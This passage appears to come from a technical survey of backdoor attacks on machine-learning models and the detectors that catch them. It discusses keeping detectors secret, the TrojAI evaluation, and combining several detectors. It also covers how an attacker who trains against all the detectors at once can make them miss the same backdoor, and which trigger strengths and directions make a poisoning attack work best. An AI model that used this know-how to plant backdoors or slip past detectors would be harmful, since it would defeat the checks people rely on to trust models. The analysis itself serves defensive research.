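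Keeping a detector secret prevents attackers from testing their models against it. TrojAI's evaluation of detectors benefited similarly from keeping its test models hidden. But Tan and Shokri's general attack on latent representations showed that secrecy gives little protection to a detector that looks for a familiar side effect of backdoors.

Needing only one success is less of an advantage when a defender uses several detectors, because the attacker has to get past all of them. If five independent detectors each catch 40% of backdoored models, together they catch

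$$1 - 0.6^5 \approx 92\%$$

But false alarms add up too, and an attacker who trains against all five at once can make them miss the same backdoor. Provenance checks are harder to train against because they don't depend on the model's behavior.

Attackers also face limits that apply whatever the detector. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) identifies three factors that determine how well a poisoning attack works: the share of poisoned data, the size and direction of the trigger, and the distribution of the clean data. The best trigger direction is the one in which clean examples become rare most quickly, because the attacker can change the model's answers there with little effect on ordinary inputs.

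*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) analyzes simple classifiers trained on normally distributed data and finds that the ASR rises with the strength of the training trigger, peaks and then falls. A very strong trigger makes the poisoned examples easy to fit, so they have little further influence on the model's weights. Experiments with ResNet-18 showed the same pattern. The most effective trigger direction was the one in which clean data vary least. A defender who knows how much clean data usually vary could find a trigger in that direction easier to spot, since even a small shift there is unusual.
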